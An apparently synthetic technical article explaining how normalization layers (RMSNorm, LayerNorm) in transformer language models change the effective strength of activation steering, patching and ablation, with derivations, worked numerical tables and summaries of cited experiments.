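# How normalization layers change the strength of activation steering and patching

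## The residual stream, normalization layers and the two kinds of edit

Activation steering and activation patching both change a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between input text and output text, while the model runs. Neither changes its trained weights. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour, such as a happier tone or the refusal of harmful requests. Patching copies activations from one run into another to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour. Nearly every edit of either kind changes both the direction and the length of the activation vector. The edited vector soon enters a normalization layer, which rescales its input to a standard size. The strength of the edit depends on this rescaling, which differs between layers of the model and between words of the text.

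### The residual stream and the pre-norm block

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports vectors of 2,304 coordinates and 26 layers for the smallest model in the family, and 4,608 coordinates and 46 layers for the largest. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately.

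Each sublayer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays in it until a later layer cancels it. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, because a vector added at layer 10 is normally still present at layer 20. Below, h is the residual-stream vector at one token position, and r is its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates).

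A sublayer does not read h itself. It reads a normalized copy. With N for a normalization layer, one layer of the model computes

u = h + Attention(N(h))

h′ = u + MLP(N(u))

and passes h′ to the next layer. This is the pre-norm arrangement. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared it with the original transformer design, which normalizes after the addition and so computes N(h + Sublayer(h)). They showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training, which let them drop the slow warm-up stage that the older design needs. For anyone editing activations the relevant difference is a simpler one. In the older design every sublayer is followed by a rescaling of the stream, whereas in a pre-norm model normalization never transforms the stream itself, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of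 a chess-playing network with the older ordering, points out. The norm of a pre-norm stream is therefore free to change from layer to layer, and in practice it grows with depth.

After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization layer N to the stream h and multiplies the result by a matrix W. This gives the logits, W N(h), which are one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from these scores. Every route from the stream to the output therefore passes through at least one normalization layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that this applies to steering, since the added vector reaches the final normalization layer through the stream, together with all the changes it has caused in the sublayers on the way.

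### What a normalization layer computes

There are two common versions. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For a vector h with d coordinates it computes

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + b

where μ is the mean of the coordinates of h, σ is their standard deviation, √((1/d) Σ (hᵢ − μ)²), and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The vector g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and b is a learned bias.

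Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and proposed RMSNorm, which omits it:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((1/d) Σ hᵢ²) = r/√d

They found that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and took 7 to 64 per cent less running time, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) lists Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among the model families that use it.

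The model computes the denominator, σ or RMS(h), from the vector being normalized, once for each token position and normalization layer, whereas the gain is the same for every input. For RMSNorm, the denominator is the norm r divided by the constant √d.

Software adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by a number near zero when a vector is close to zero. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *RMSNorm*, ε goes inside the square root, so the denominator is √(ε + (1/d) Σ hᵢ²). It defaults to the machine precision, about 0.0000001 for 32-bit floating-point numbers.

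For example, the vector h = (7, 7, −1, −1) has a norm of 10, because its squares add up to 100, and an RMS of 5, because their average is 25. With the gain set to 1 and the bias and ε set to 0, RMSNorm divides h by 5 to get (1.4, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2). With the same settings, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get (4, 4, −4, −4), then divides by the standard deviation, 4, to get (1, 1, −1, −1). The table repeats the calculation for 2h and for h with 3 subtracted from every coordinate.

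| Vector | Norm | RMS | RMSNorm result | σ | LayerNorm result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, −1, −1) | 10 | 5 | (1.4, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2) | 4 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (14, 14, −2, −2) | 20 | 10 | (1.4, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2) | 8 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, −4, −4) | 8 | 4 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

Doubling the vector changes neither result, because multiplying h by any positive number k also multiplies the denominator by k, and the two factors cancel. Ba and colleagues proved this for LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm. The ε term makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but for a vector like this one it changes the denominator only in the eighth decimal place. The last row of the table shows that LayerNorm also removes any constant added to all the coordinates, while RMSNorm does not. The two give the same result when the mean is already zero.

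Before applying the gain, RMSNorm moves every vector onto a sphere of radius √d, which is 2 in the example. The gain then stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid centred on the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. The length of the vector that reaches the sublayer may therefore vary somewhat with direction, but it still does not depend on r.

Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This simplification is reasonable for working out what a model's weights do, but it is riskier for interventions, because the variable scaling is the normalization layer's denominator, and editing the vector generally changes that denominator too.

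### Normalized outputs in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 departs from the plain pre-norm block in one respect. To stabilize training, the Gemma Team put an RMSNorm on the output of each sublayer as well as on its input:

h′ = h + N_out(Sublayer(N_in(h)))

*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) named this arrangement and studied it in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. A plain pre-norm sublayer can add an output of any length to the stream. In Gemma 2, the output normalization first fixes that length, apart from the effect of the gain, which the model stores as 1 plus a learned number. The stream itself remains unnormalized.

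For the attention block, this means two successive divisions, which *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes as a single formula. What position i receives from an earlier position j is divided by the stream's denominator at j, and the sum over all the earlier positions is then divided by a denominator of its own. A researcher who edits the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) makes the change before the second division. An edit to the stream itself enters the stream without going through that division.

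### Steering by addition

The standard way to steer is to replace h, at a chosen layer and at chosen token positions, with

h + αs

where s is a vector of length 1, the steering direction, and α is the steering coefficient. Since s has length 1, α is the length of what the researcher adds.

The direction usually comes from comparing a model's activations on different prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on "Love", then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model wrote about how beautiful the other person was. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90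 per cent.

A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy direction. The method of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of contrasting pairs, and the difference of means has become the usual recipe:

v = (average of h over examples with the behaviour) − (average of h over examples without it)

s = v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the norm of v. To find a direction for refusal, for example, Vu and Nguyen recorded activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions and subtracted the averages, although they took their recordings just after the normalization layers instead of from the raw stream.

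Not everyone divides by ‖v‖. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps the raw difference at its original length, and many others also add αv. A coefficient of 2 on a raw vector of norm 8 is then the same edit as α = 16 on a unit direction. Turner and colleagues say their coefficients are typically below 15, but these can't be compared with someone else's α without knowing the lengths of the vectors. Papers also differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues align it with a chosen position in the prompt, contrastive activation addition applies it at every position after the prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues apply it at every position of the prompt.

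### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is used to find which parts of a model handle a particular piece of information. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components handle the landmark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of the MLP in layer 5, with the saved value from the Louvre prompt. They measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat this for the other layers. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large movement points to a component that handles the landmark rather than one that handles English grammar or the fact that the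 answer is a place.

Researchers often report the result as a fraction. In a study of how models count letters, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), the experimenters copied activations from a clean run, where the prompt was intact, into a corrupted run, where they had altered the word or the letter to count. Their score was

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's performance on the clean prompt's answer in that run. A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it restored everything. Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour instead of whether it is sufficient, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree. If the model needs two components together, restoring either of them alone achieves nothing, while corrupting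 either one breaks the behaviour.

Ablation removes something without putting another run's activation in its place. Zero ablation overwrites a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a model's activations, and they generally prefer patching to both because it tends to keep the activations closer to ones the model normally produces. One can also ablate a direction. Writing c for the cosine between h and s, the part of h that lies along s has length rc (with a minus sign if it points the other way), and directional ablation subtracts it:

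h − rcs

This is steering with α = −rc, a coefficient that adjusts itself at every token.

It matters a good deal how much of the stream a patch replaces. The letter-counting study swaps the entire hidden state at one layer and token. Everything in h then comes from the other run, its norm included, and the next normalization layer divides at that position by exactly the denominator it used in the other run. Patching one component is a narrower edit, and it is a standard mode in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers. If o is the component's contribution to the stream in the current run and o* its contribution in the other run, the stream changes from h to

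h + (o* − o)

which has the same form as steering: a vector added to an otherwise untouched stream. Zero ablation gives h − o. The norm of the result will in general match neither run. If h is (7, 7, −1, −1) and the component contributed (4, 4, −4, −4), removing it leaves (3, 3, 3, 3), and the norm falls from 10 to 6.

Experience with steering suggests that the size of α matters, even though a normalization layer discards the length of whatever vector it receives. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the familiar pattern in which too small a coefficient leaves the behaviour unchanged and too large a one ruins the text. In their experiments, the model's prediction error on ordinary text rose on both sides of α = 0. Vu and Nguyen hold that RMSNorm makes an activation's direction matter, and not its magnitude. Yet they also report that steering coefficients are hard to tune because they are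 highly sensitive to the norms of the activations at each layer. These findings leave open why the length of the edit and the length of the activation both matter.

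## What one normalization layer does to an added vector

Before applying its gain, a normalization layer rescales every vector to the same length, so an edit to the stream affects the next sublayer only if it changes the stream's direction. The angle between h and h + αs depends on how large α is compared with r, so both lengths matter even though the layer discards the length of the sum.

### How far the vector turns and how much the rest shrinks

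Any activation is the sum of a part along the steering direction s and a part at right angles to it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write this as

h = rc s + r√(1 − c²) v

where v is a vector of length 1 at right angles to s. Steering changes only the first part:

h + αs = (rc + α) s + r√(1 − c²) v

By Pythagoras's theorem, the new norm is

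‖h + αs‖ = √((rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²)) = √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

Aparin and Gaintseva call the cosine between an activation and s its concept score. It was c before the edit. Dividing the part along s by the new norm gives the score after the edit:

γ = (rc + α)/√(r² + 2rcα + α²)

With the gain set to 1, RMSNorm multiplies h by √d/r in the unedited run and multiplies h + αs by √d/‖h + αs‖ in the edited one. The sublayer's new input is therefore

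RMSNorm(h + αs) = (r/‖h + αs‖) RMSNorm(h) + (α√d/‖h + αs‖) s

The first term is the old input multiplied by r/‖h + αs‖, and the second is the edit. This factor also rescales everything else h encoded at that token, such as the topic or the word's grammatical role, even though the researcher did not edit it directly.

Suppose that α is 40 and s is at right angles to h, so that c = 0. The same edit then has very different effects on activations of different norms:

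| r | Norm after the edit | γ | Turn | Size of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 402.0 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 99.5% |
| 100 | 107.7 | 0.37 | 21.8° | 93% |
| 20 | 44.7 | 0.89 | 63.4° | 45% |

The sublayer receives nearly the same input as before at r = 400, but at r = 20 the edit dominates and less than half of the original signal remains. For a given c, the effect depends only on α/r, the relative strength of the edit, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula for γ by r leaves an expression in c and α/r. An edit with α = 40 at r = 400 therefore has the same effect as one with α = 2 at r = 20.

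The effect also depends on the starting cosine, c. With r = 100 and α = 40 again, if h points partly towards s (c = 0.5), the vector turns by 16.1° and everything else keeps 80 per cent of its size. If h points partly away from s (c = −0.5), the vector turns by 23.4° and everything else grows to 115 per cent of its size. This growth occurs because the edit cancels part of h and shortens the vector, so the layer divides by a smaller number. For positive α, the edit shortens the vector whenever c is negative and α is less than 2r|c|.

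For example, subtracting 3 from every coordinate of the vector (7, 7, −1, −1) is an edit of length 6 against the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). The edit removes the vector's component along that direction and leaves the rest, (4, 4, −4, −4), unchanged. But the vector's norm falls from 10 to 8, so RMSNorm scales the rest to (1, 1, −1, −1) after the edit, compared with (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8) before it.

Raising α brings diminishing returns. Aparin and Gaintseva solve the formula for the coefficient that reaches a chosen concept score:

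α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Starting from c = 0, reaching a score of 0.5 requires a coefficient of about 0.58r, a score of 0.9 requires 2.1r, and a score of 0.99 requires 7r. As α grows without limit, the normalized vector approaches √d s, which doesn't depend on h. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this ceiling in a proof about very strong steering. Because the sublayers' inputs are normalized, their total output in response to the edit stays bounded however large α becomes.

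Vu and Nguyen treat vector addition as a restricted form of rotation. Once the norm is fixed, adding αs to h rotates h by less than 180° in the plane containing both vectors. A positive α turns h towards s but never past it.

An edit can turn a vector only slightly and still greatly disturb everything else in it. If h has norm 100 and already lies almost along s, with c = 0.99, then adding s with α = 100 turns h by only 4°. But the norm doubles, so normalization shrinks everything else in the vector to half its size. Something similar can happen with massive activations, which are single coordinates far larger than the rest. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, reason that such a coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes, because the computation depends mainly on direction.

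An experiment on a video generator suggests that this is too optimistic. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) edited Wan2.1-1.3B, a pre-norm transformer that produces video from text. They set the model's outlier coordinate at selected tokens to a multiple of its largest value, then measured how much the next layer's attention and MLP sublayers added to the stream, over 100 paired generations. At 2.5 times the largest value, the attention output at the edited tokens fell to 0.50 of its normal size and the MLP output to 0.52. Erasing the coordinate raised the outputs to between 1.3 and 1.5 times normal. At unedited tokens inside the frames, the MLP outputs stayed close to normal, as expected when each token has its own denominator. The attention outputs there changed slightly, to 0.89 and 1.07 of normal, since attention carries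 information between tokens. Both changes at the edited tokens go in the direction that the formula predicts, but the shrinking of the other coordinates may not explain the whole effect, because the outlier coordinate also enters the sublayers directly.

### Small edits

When α is small compared with r, a simpler formula shows which part of an edit survives. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in a layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Write u = h/r for the direction of h, and add a small vector e to h. The numerator of √d h/r changes by e. The norm r changes by uᵀe, which is the length of the part of e that lies along h. By the quotient rule, the output changes by

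√d (e/r − h(uᵀe)/r²) = (√d/r)(e − u(uᵀe))

so the Jacobian of RMSNorm, without the gain, is

J = (√d/r)(I − uuᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets removes the part of e along h and leaves the part across it alone. The factor in front divides what is left by r/√d, which is RMS(h). *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, derives the same matrix and describes normalization as a counterweight to the stretching that happens in the sublayers: if an earlier operation has inflated the vector, the next normalization layer shrinks any disturbance by the same factor.

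For a steering edit, e = αs, and the change in the output is

(α√d/r)(s − cu)

with length (α√d/r)√(1 − c²). This gives exact conditions for the two extremes.

A normalization layer undoes an edit completely when s points along h or directly against it, so that c is 1 or −1. This holds for edits of any size, unless the edit pushes the vector through zero, which reverses the sign of the output. At any other angle, part of the edit survives. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) found that the projection has a negligible effect on how many independent directions pass through a network at initialization, which makes sense because it removes only one direction out of thousands. But that direction is always the direction of the current activation, h, so an edit that only lengthens h is removed entirely.

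The layer amplifies a small edit, in the sense that the output changes by more than the input did, when

RMS(h) < √(1 − c²)

For an edit at right angles to h, this means an RMS below 1, or a norm below √d. In the smallest Gemma 2 model d is 2,304, so the threshold is a norm of 48. The next table applies the edit of length 40 in a model of that width, again with c = 0 and a gain of 1:

| r | RMS(h) | Change in output, from the Jacobian | Actual change in output |
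|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 96 | 50.5 |

The layer shrinks the edit from 40 to about 5 at r = 400 and enlarges it to about 50 at r = 20. The Jacobian estimate is accurate at r = 400, about 6 per cent too high at r = 100, and useless at r = 20, where the edit is twice as long as the activation and too large for a linear approximation.

Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether we measure the change in absolute length or relative to the vector. The output always has length √d, which is 48 here, so the change in the first row is 10 per cent of the output's length. The edit was also 10 per cent of the length of h. RMSNorm keeps the part of a small edit that is perpendicular to h at the same fraction of the vector's length, so the resulting change in the output has a length of √d times that fraction.

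The gradient at an activation measures how much a small edit there would change the model's prediction error, so it can be used to check the division by r in a trained model. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates from a token's vector one at a time, and measured the RMS and the length of the gradient each time. If sensitivity is proportional to 1/RMS, the RMS multiplied by the gradient's length should stay constant. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5 per cent, so this tests the relationship only over a narrow range of norms.

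The constant ε in the denominator lets a small fraction of the added vector's component along h survive normalization. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in its Jacobian for LayerNorm. A change along the centred vector has ε/(σ² + ε) times the effect of an equally large change perpendicular to it, which is negligible for ordinary activations. ε also limits amplification before the gain to 1/√ε, or roughly 3,200 times for an ε of 0.0000001. This limit matters only for vectors close to zero.

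### What the gain and the mean subtraction add

With the gain included, the edit arrives at the sublayer as

(α√d/‖h + αs‖)(g ⊙ s)

An uneven gain makes some steering directions stronger than others, whereas a uniform gain would scale the edit and everything else equally. If half the coordinates have a gain of 2 and the other half a gain of 0.5, a direction that uses only the first half is four times as long after the gain is applied as one that uses only the second, with the same α and r. A direction that mixes the two halves rotates towards the high-gain coordinates, so the cosine at the sublayer's input generally differs from γ. McClendon and colleagues found reduced gains on the large-activation coordinates in general, including the largest, so an edit along one of these coordinates is shortened at this step.

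For small edits, the gain multiplies the Jacobian from the left, as *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) derives. The gain therefore acts after the division has removed the part of the edit along h, and cannot restore it. The gain does affect whether an edit can grow. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that RMSNorm can multiply the length of a gradient by at most the largest gain divided by the RMS of the activation. The same limit applies to a small edit, because edits and gradients pass through the same matrix in opposite directions. With a largest gain of 5, for instance, some edits could grow even at an RMS of 4.

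Gains also differ between layers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training at low numerical precision, found that gains generally increase with depth. Gains often reached about 100 in models with ordinary softmax attention, against about 2 in models with linear attention, a cheaper variant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a layer whose RMSNorm amplifies the residual stream far more than any other layer's, and traces the emergence of massive activations to that layer. A large gain does not by itself prove that a layer is sensitive to steering, because the weights that follow may be correspondingly small. Merging the gain into those weights leaves the model's computation unchanged, so the effect of an edit depends on how the gain and the weights together act on the direction s.

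In a model with LayerNorm, the mean subtraction affects the edit too. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this subtraction removes the part of the vector along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The rest of LayerNorm, before the gain and bias, scales what remains to length √d. All the formulas above therefore carry over once one subtracts the mean from both h and s. If m is the mean of the coordinates of s, the effective coefficient is

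α√(1 − dm²)

and σ√d takes the place of r. One must also recompute the cosine c from the centred vectors.

The Jacobian of LayerNorm removes two directions, the one in which all coordinates are equal and the one along the centred activation. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the two are perpendicular, so neither removal affects the other. LayerNorm entirely removes a steering vector whose coordinates are all equal, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues have to exclude this case from their result on strong steering.

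### Two weak layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Researchers have traced a failure of steering to a particular normalization layer in at least one model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied what reinforcement learning changes in a model that learns to solve mathematics problems. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained a steering vector at each of its 28 layers, one layer per run, rewarding the model for correct answers. The length of each vector was not fixed, so training set the steering coefficient as well as the direction. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, including problems from the AIME and AMC competitions.

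The vectors worked well at most layers, but not at layers 23 and 24. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, both when the model samples its answers from its predicted probabilities and when it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding).

| Vector trained at | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| No layer (base model) | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Layer 22 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
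| Layer 24 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| Layer 25 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| All layers at once | 42.9 | 42.6 |

With sampling, the two weak layers score about 15 points lower than their neighbours. The gap is too large to be noise, since the scores for layers 23 and 24 varied by only about 2 points between evaluation runs. The gap is smaller with greedy decoding but still present. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other model in the study, has no comparable dip. Its sampled scores for layers 22 to 25 lie between 21.1 and 22.5.

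To find the source of the problem, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector added to the stream after layer 24 passes through the input normalization of layer 25 before reaching the attention block. When they placed the vector just after that normalization, accuracy largely recovered to the level of layer 25. They conclude that the normalization layer causes the problem by limiting the vector's effect.

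The experiment shows where the problem occurs, but not whether the gain or the denominator causes it. A vector added after the normalization layer avoids both, and it no longer rescales everything else in the attention block's input. It also enters only the attention block, while a vector added to the stream also reaches the MLP and all the later layers. Any of these differences could explain the recovery. Training could have compensated for a large denominator with a longer vector, so a large denominator seems an insufficient explanation, unless training stopped too soon or the longer vector did damage elsewhere.

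Simple weakening does not explain the scores well either. Even if the normalization layers in layer 25 had cancelled the vector entirely, it would still have travelled along the stream to the end of that layer, where the successful layer-25 vector was added. Training at layer 24 could then have found the same vector and reached about 38 per cent instead of 21. The low score suggests that passing the vector through the normalization layer disturbed the attention block or made a good vector hard to find in training. A high gain on the wrong coordinates might do either. But the vector from layer 22 also passed through the input normalization of layer 25, and it reached 35.5 per cent, so the problem must depend on the particular vector or on what the layers in between had already done with it.

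## Why the norm still matters after normalization

The length of h does not affect what the next sublayer computes, because RMSNorm gives the same result for h and 2h. But the model adds that sublayer's output to h itself, not to the normalized copy, so an output of a given length changes the direction of h less when h is longer.

### Multiplying the stream by β

Write F(N(h)) for the output that a sublayer adds to the stream, and multiply h by a positive number β. Since N(βh) = N(h), apart from the tiny effect of ε, the stream after the sublayer is

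βh + F(N(βh)) = βh + F(N(h)) = β(h + (1/β)F(N(h)))

When the residual stream h is scaled by β, the next normalization layer cancels that factor. Its output is the same as if h had stayed unchanged and the sublayer's output had been divided by β. Doubling the stream therefore has the same effect on the next sublayer's input as halving the current sublayer's output.

Only the first sublayer after the edit is sure to compute exactly what it did before. The second receives an input in which the first sublayer's output has less weight, so it may compute something different, and the differences build up with depth. For example, suppose h has a norm of 100 and sublayer 1 adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. Sublayer 2 then adds a vector in a new direction, whose length is 100 times the cosine between the stream and the output of sublayer 1. Sublayer 3 responds to the output of sublayer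 2 in the same way. The table shows what happens if β is 4. The share is the length of each part divided by the norm of the final stream.

| Part of the stream | Length, β = 1 | Length, β = 4 | Share, β = 1 | Share, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 100 | 400 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Output of sublayer 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Output of sublayer 2 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 0.35 | 0.031 |
| Output of sublayer 3 | 37.1 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.008 |

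Sublayer 1's share falls by a factor of about 3, sublayer 2's by about 12 and sublayer 3's by about 39. For large β, the three shares are proportional to 1/β, 1/β² and 1/β³. Real sublayers don't respond in exact proportion, but the example suggests that lengthening the stream most harms computations that need several sublayers in a row. Shortening it has the opposite effect. With β = 0.5, the original vector makes up only 0.41 of the final norm instead of 0.79.

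A steering edit changes the direction of the residual stream and also multiplies its norm by β = ‖h + αs‖/r, where r is the norm of h. For an edit at right angles to h with α = 40, β is 1.005 at r = 400 but 2.24 at r = 20. In the second case, both h and everything that later sublayers add have 45 per cent of their former weight after normalization.

An edit can change the direction and the norm of h by different amounts. Doubling the norm halves the weight of later outputs, even if h was already nearly aligned with s and barely turns. An edit that cancels part of h gives later outputs more weight. Aparin and Gaintseva varied the angle and the norm separately, and they argue for describing a steering edit with two numbers instead of one coefficient.

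Over several layers, the magnitude of the stream matters because it determines how much the later layers can still change the result. McClendon and colleagues call the magnitude "close to free in the forward direction", which is a good description only of a single sublayer's input.

### How large the later outputs are

The same argument applies to unedited models, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out. The norm of the stream differs between tokens, but normalization discards this information before the sublayer can use it. Training can therefore match the size of a sublayer's output to the norm only on average. The output is too weak for tokens with an unusually large norm and too strong for those with a small one.

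An obvious repair is to multiply each output by the current size of the stream:

h′ = h + ρF(N(h)), where ρ = RMS(h)

With a gain of 1, h equals ρN(h), so the right-hand side is ρ(N(h) + F(N(h))). Multiplying h by β now multiplies h′ by β too, without changing the direction of the stream at any later layer. Figliolia and Millidge found this rule highly unstable in training. Early on, sublayer outputs point largely along their inputs, so each layer lengthens the stream by some factor, and the factors compound. Their final design removes the part of each output that lies along the stream and tracks the norm separately. In their comparisons, norms in standard models were up to 120 times as large as in this design.

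In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the size of sublayer outputs with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream's norm, the outputs were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Training could in principle compensate with larger weights in the late layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, works against this. An edit that lengthens the stream in the second half of such a model weakens outputs that are already small relative to the stream.

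Csordás and colleagues also found that many sublayer outputs in the first half of the model point partly against the residual stream, which they interpret as erasing what is there. An added vector may therefore shrink on its way to the model's output. But each sublayer can remove only a limited amount, because normalization fixes the size of its input however large α is.

This limit can be very high. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several models. Llama 2 7B has 64 sublayers, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. The fourth adds extreme values to a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values stay in the residual stream until the 62nd sublayer cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. The sublayers in between typically make contributions to those coordinates that are 100 to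 1,000 times smaller than the extreme values.

Sun and colleagues explain how an MLP can produce such a large output from a normalized input. On the affected coordinates the output is roughly

λ(q·x)²

where x is the normalized input, q is a fixed direction and λ is a number that depends on the weights. Since x has length √d, before any gain, the output can't exceed λd. But λ is exceptionally large for these coordinates, and the output is enormous whenever x points along q.

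The output of the sublayer that cancels the extreme values also depends on the direction of its input, not its length. If a researcher doubled the whole stream at one of these tokens halfway through the model, this sublayer, the 62nd, should add roughly the same values as before. That would cancel only half of the doubled outlier and leave an outlier of the original size in the stream.

All of this assumes that the model adds up the outputs of its sublayers, but a few recent models don't. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a method from the developers of the Kimi models, who call the shrinking share of each layer "dilution". Their Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a softmax-weighted sum of earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents a model with a version of this, in which outputs add up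 as usual within groups of eight sublayers and each sublayer reads a weighted combination of the group totals. The model normalizes the totals before computing the weights, so their norms do not determine the weights, although a learned gain can restore some of the difference. A vector added to one group's total would reach later sublayers with a weight that varies by token and by sublayer, so the factor 1/β does not carry over unchanged.

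### When the coefficient grows without limit

In an ordinary pre-norm model, the stream after the last layer of a steered run is

h + αs + R(α)

where h is the stream at the steered layer before the edit, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later sublayers add. The logits are W N(h + αs + R(α)). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 4.1, that when the edit covers every token position the logits approach

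W N(s) as α → ∞, and W N(−s) as α → −∞

Neither limit contains h. With a strong enough edit, the model predicts the same next token whatever the prompt was.

The proof depends on R(α) staying bounded. A normalization layer's output has a maximum length, determined by d, the gain, and the bias if there is one. An attention block's output is also bounded, because it takes weighted averages of linear functions of these normalized vectors, with weights that add up to 1. An MLP's output is bounded because it is a continuous function of a bounded input. There are finitely many sublayers, so the length of R(α) can't exceed C, the sum of their maximum output lengths. As α grows, αs becomes arbitrarily long while the length of h + R(α) never exceeds r + C. The direction of the total therefore approaches that of s, and the final normalization layer discards the total's length. The result also holds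 for the Gemma 2 design, where normalizing each sublayer's output limits its length directly.

The bound also shows how fast the direction converges. Once α is larger than r + C, the sine of the angle between the final stream and s is at most (r + C)/α. If r + C were 1,000, an edit with α = 2,000 would leave an angle of at most 30°, and an edit with α = 20,000 would leave an angle of less than 3°. The actual angle may be much smaller.

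The limit depends only on the final gain and W (and the final bias, if there is one), not on the weights of the layers between the edit and the output. Those layers still run, but β grows roughly in proportion to α, so the contribution of their outputs shrinks to zero. Something similar happens without steering at tokens with massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that normalization produces almost the same vector each time at these tokens, and they compare these vectors to built-in parameters of the model.

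### Predictions from a model without normalization

Proposition 4.1 covers only extreme coefficients. For ordinary coefficients, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove three theorems about a much simpler model, which has no normalization layers and no sublayers after the edit. Each context has its own freely trained vector h, and the logits are W h. Steering changes them to W(h + αv), where v is the raw difference of means, so the length of the added vector depends on the length of v as well as on α.

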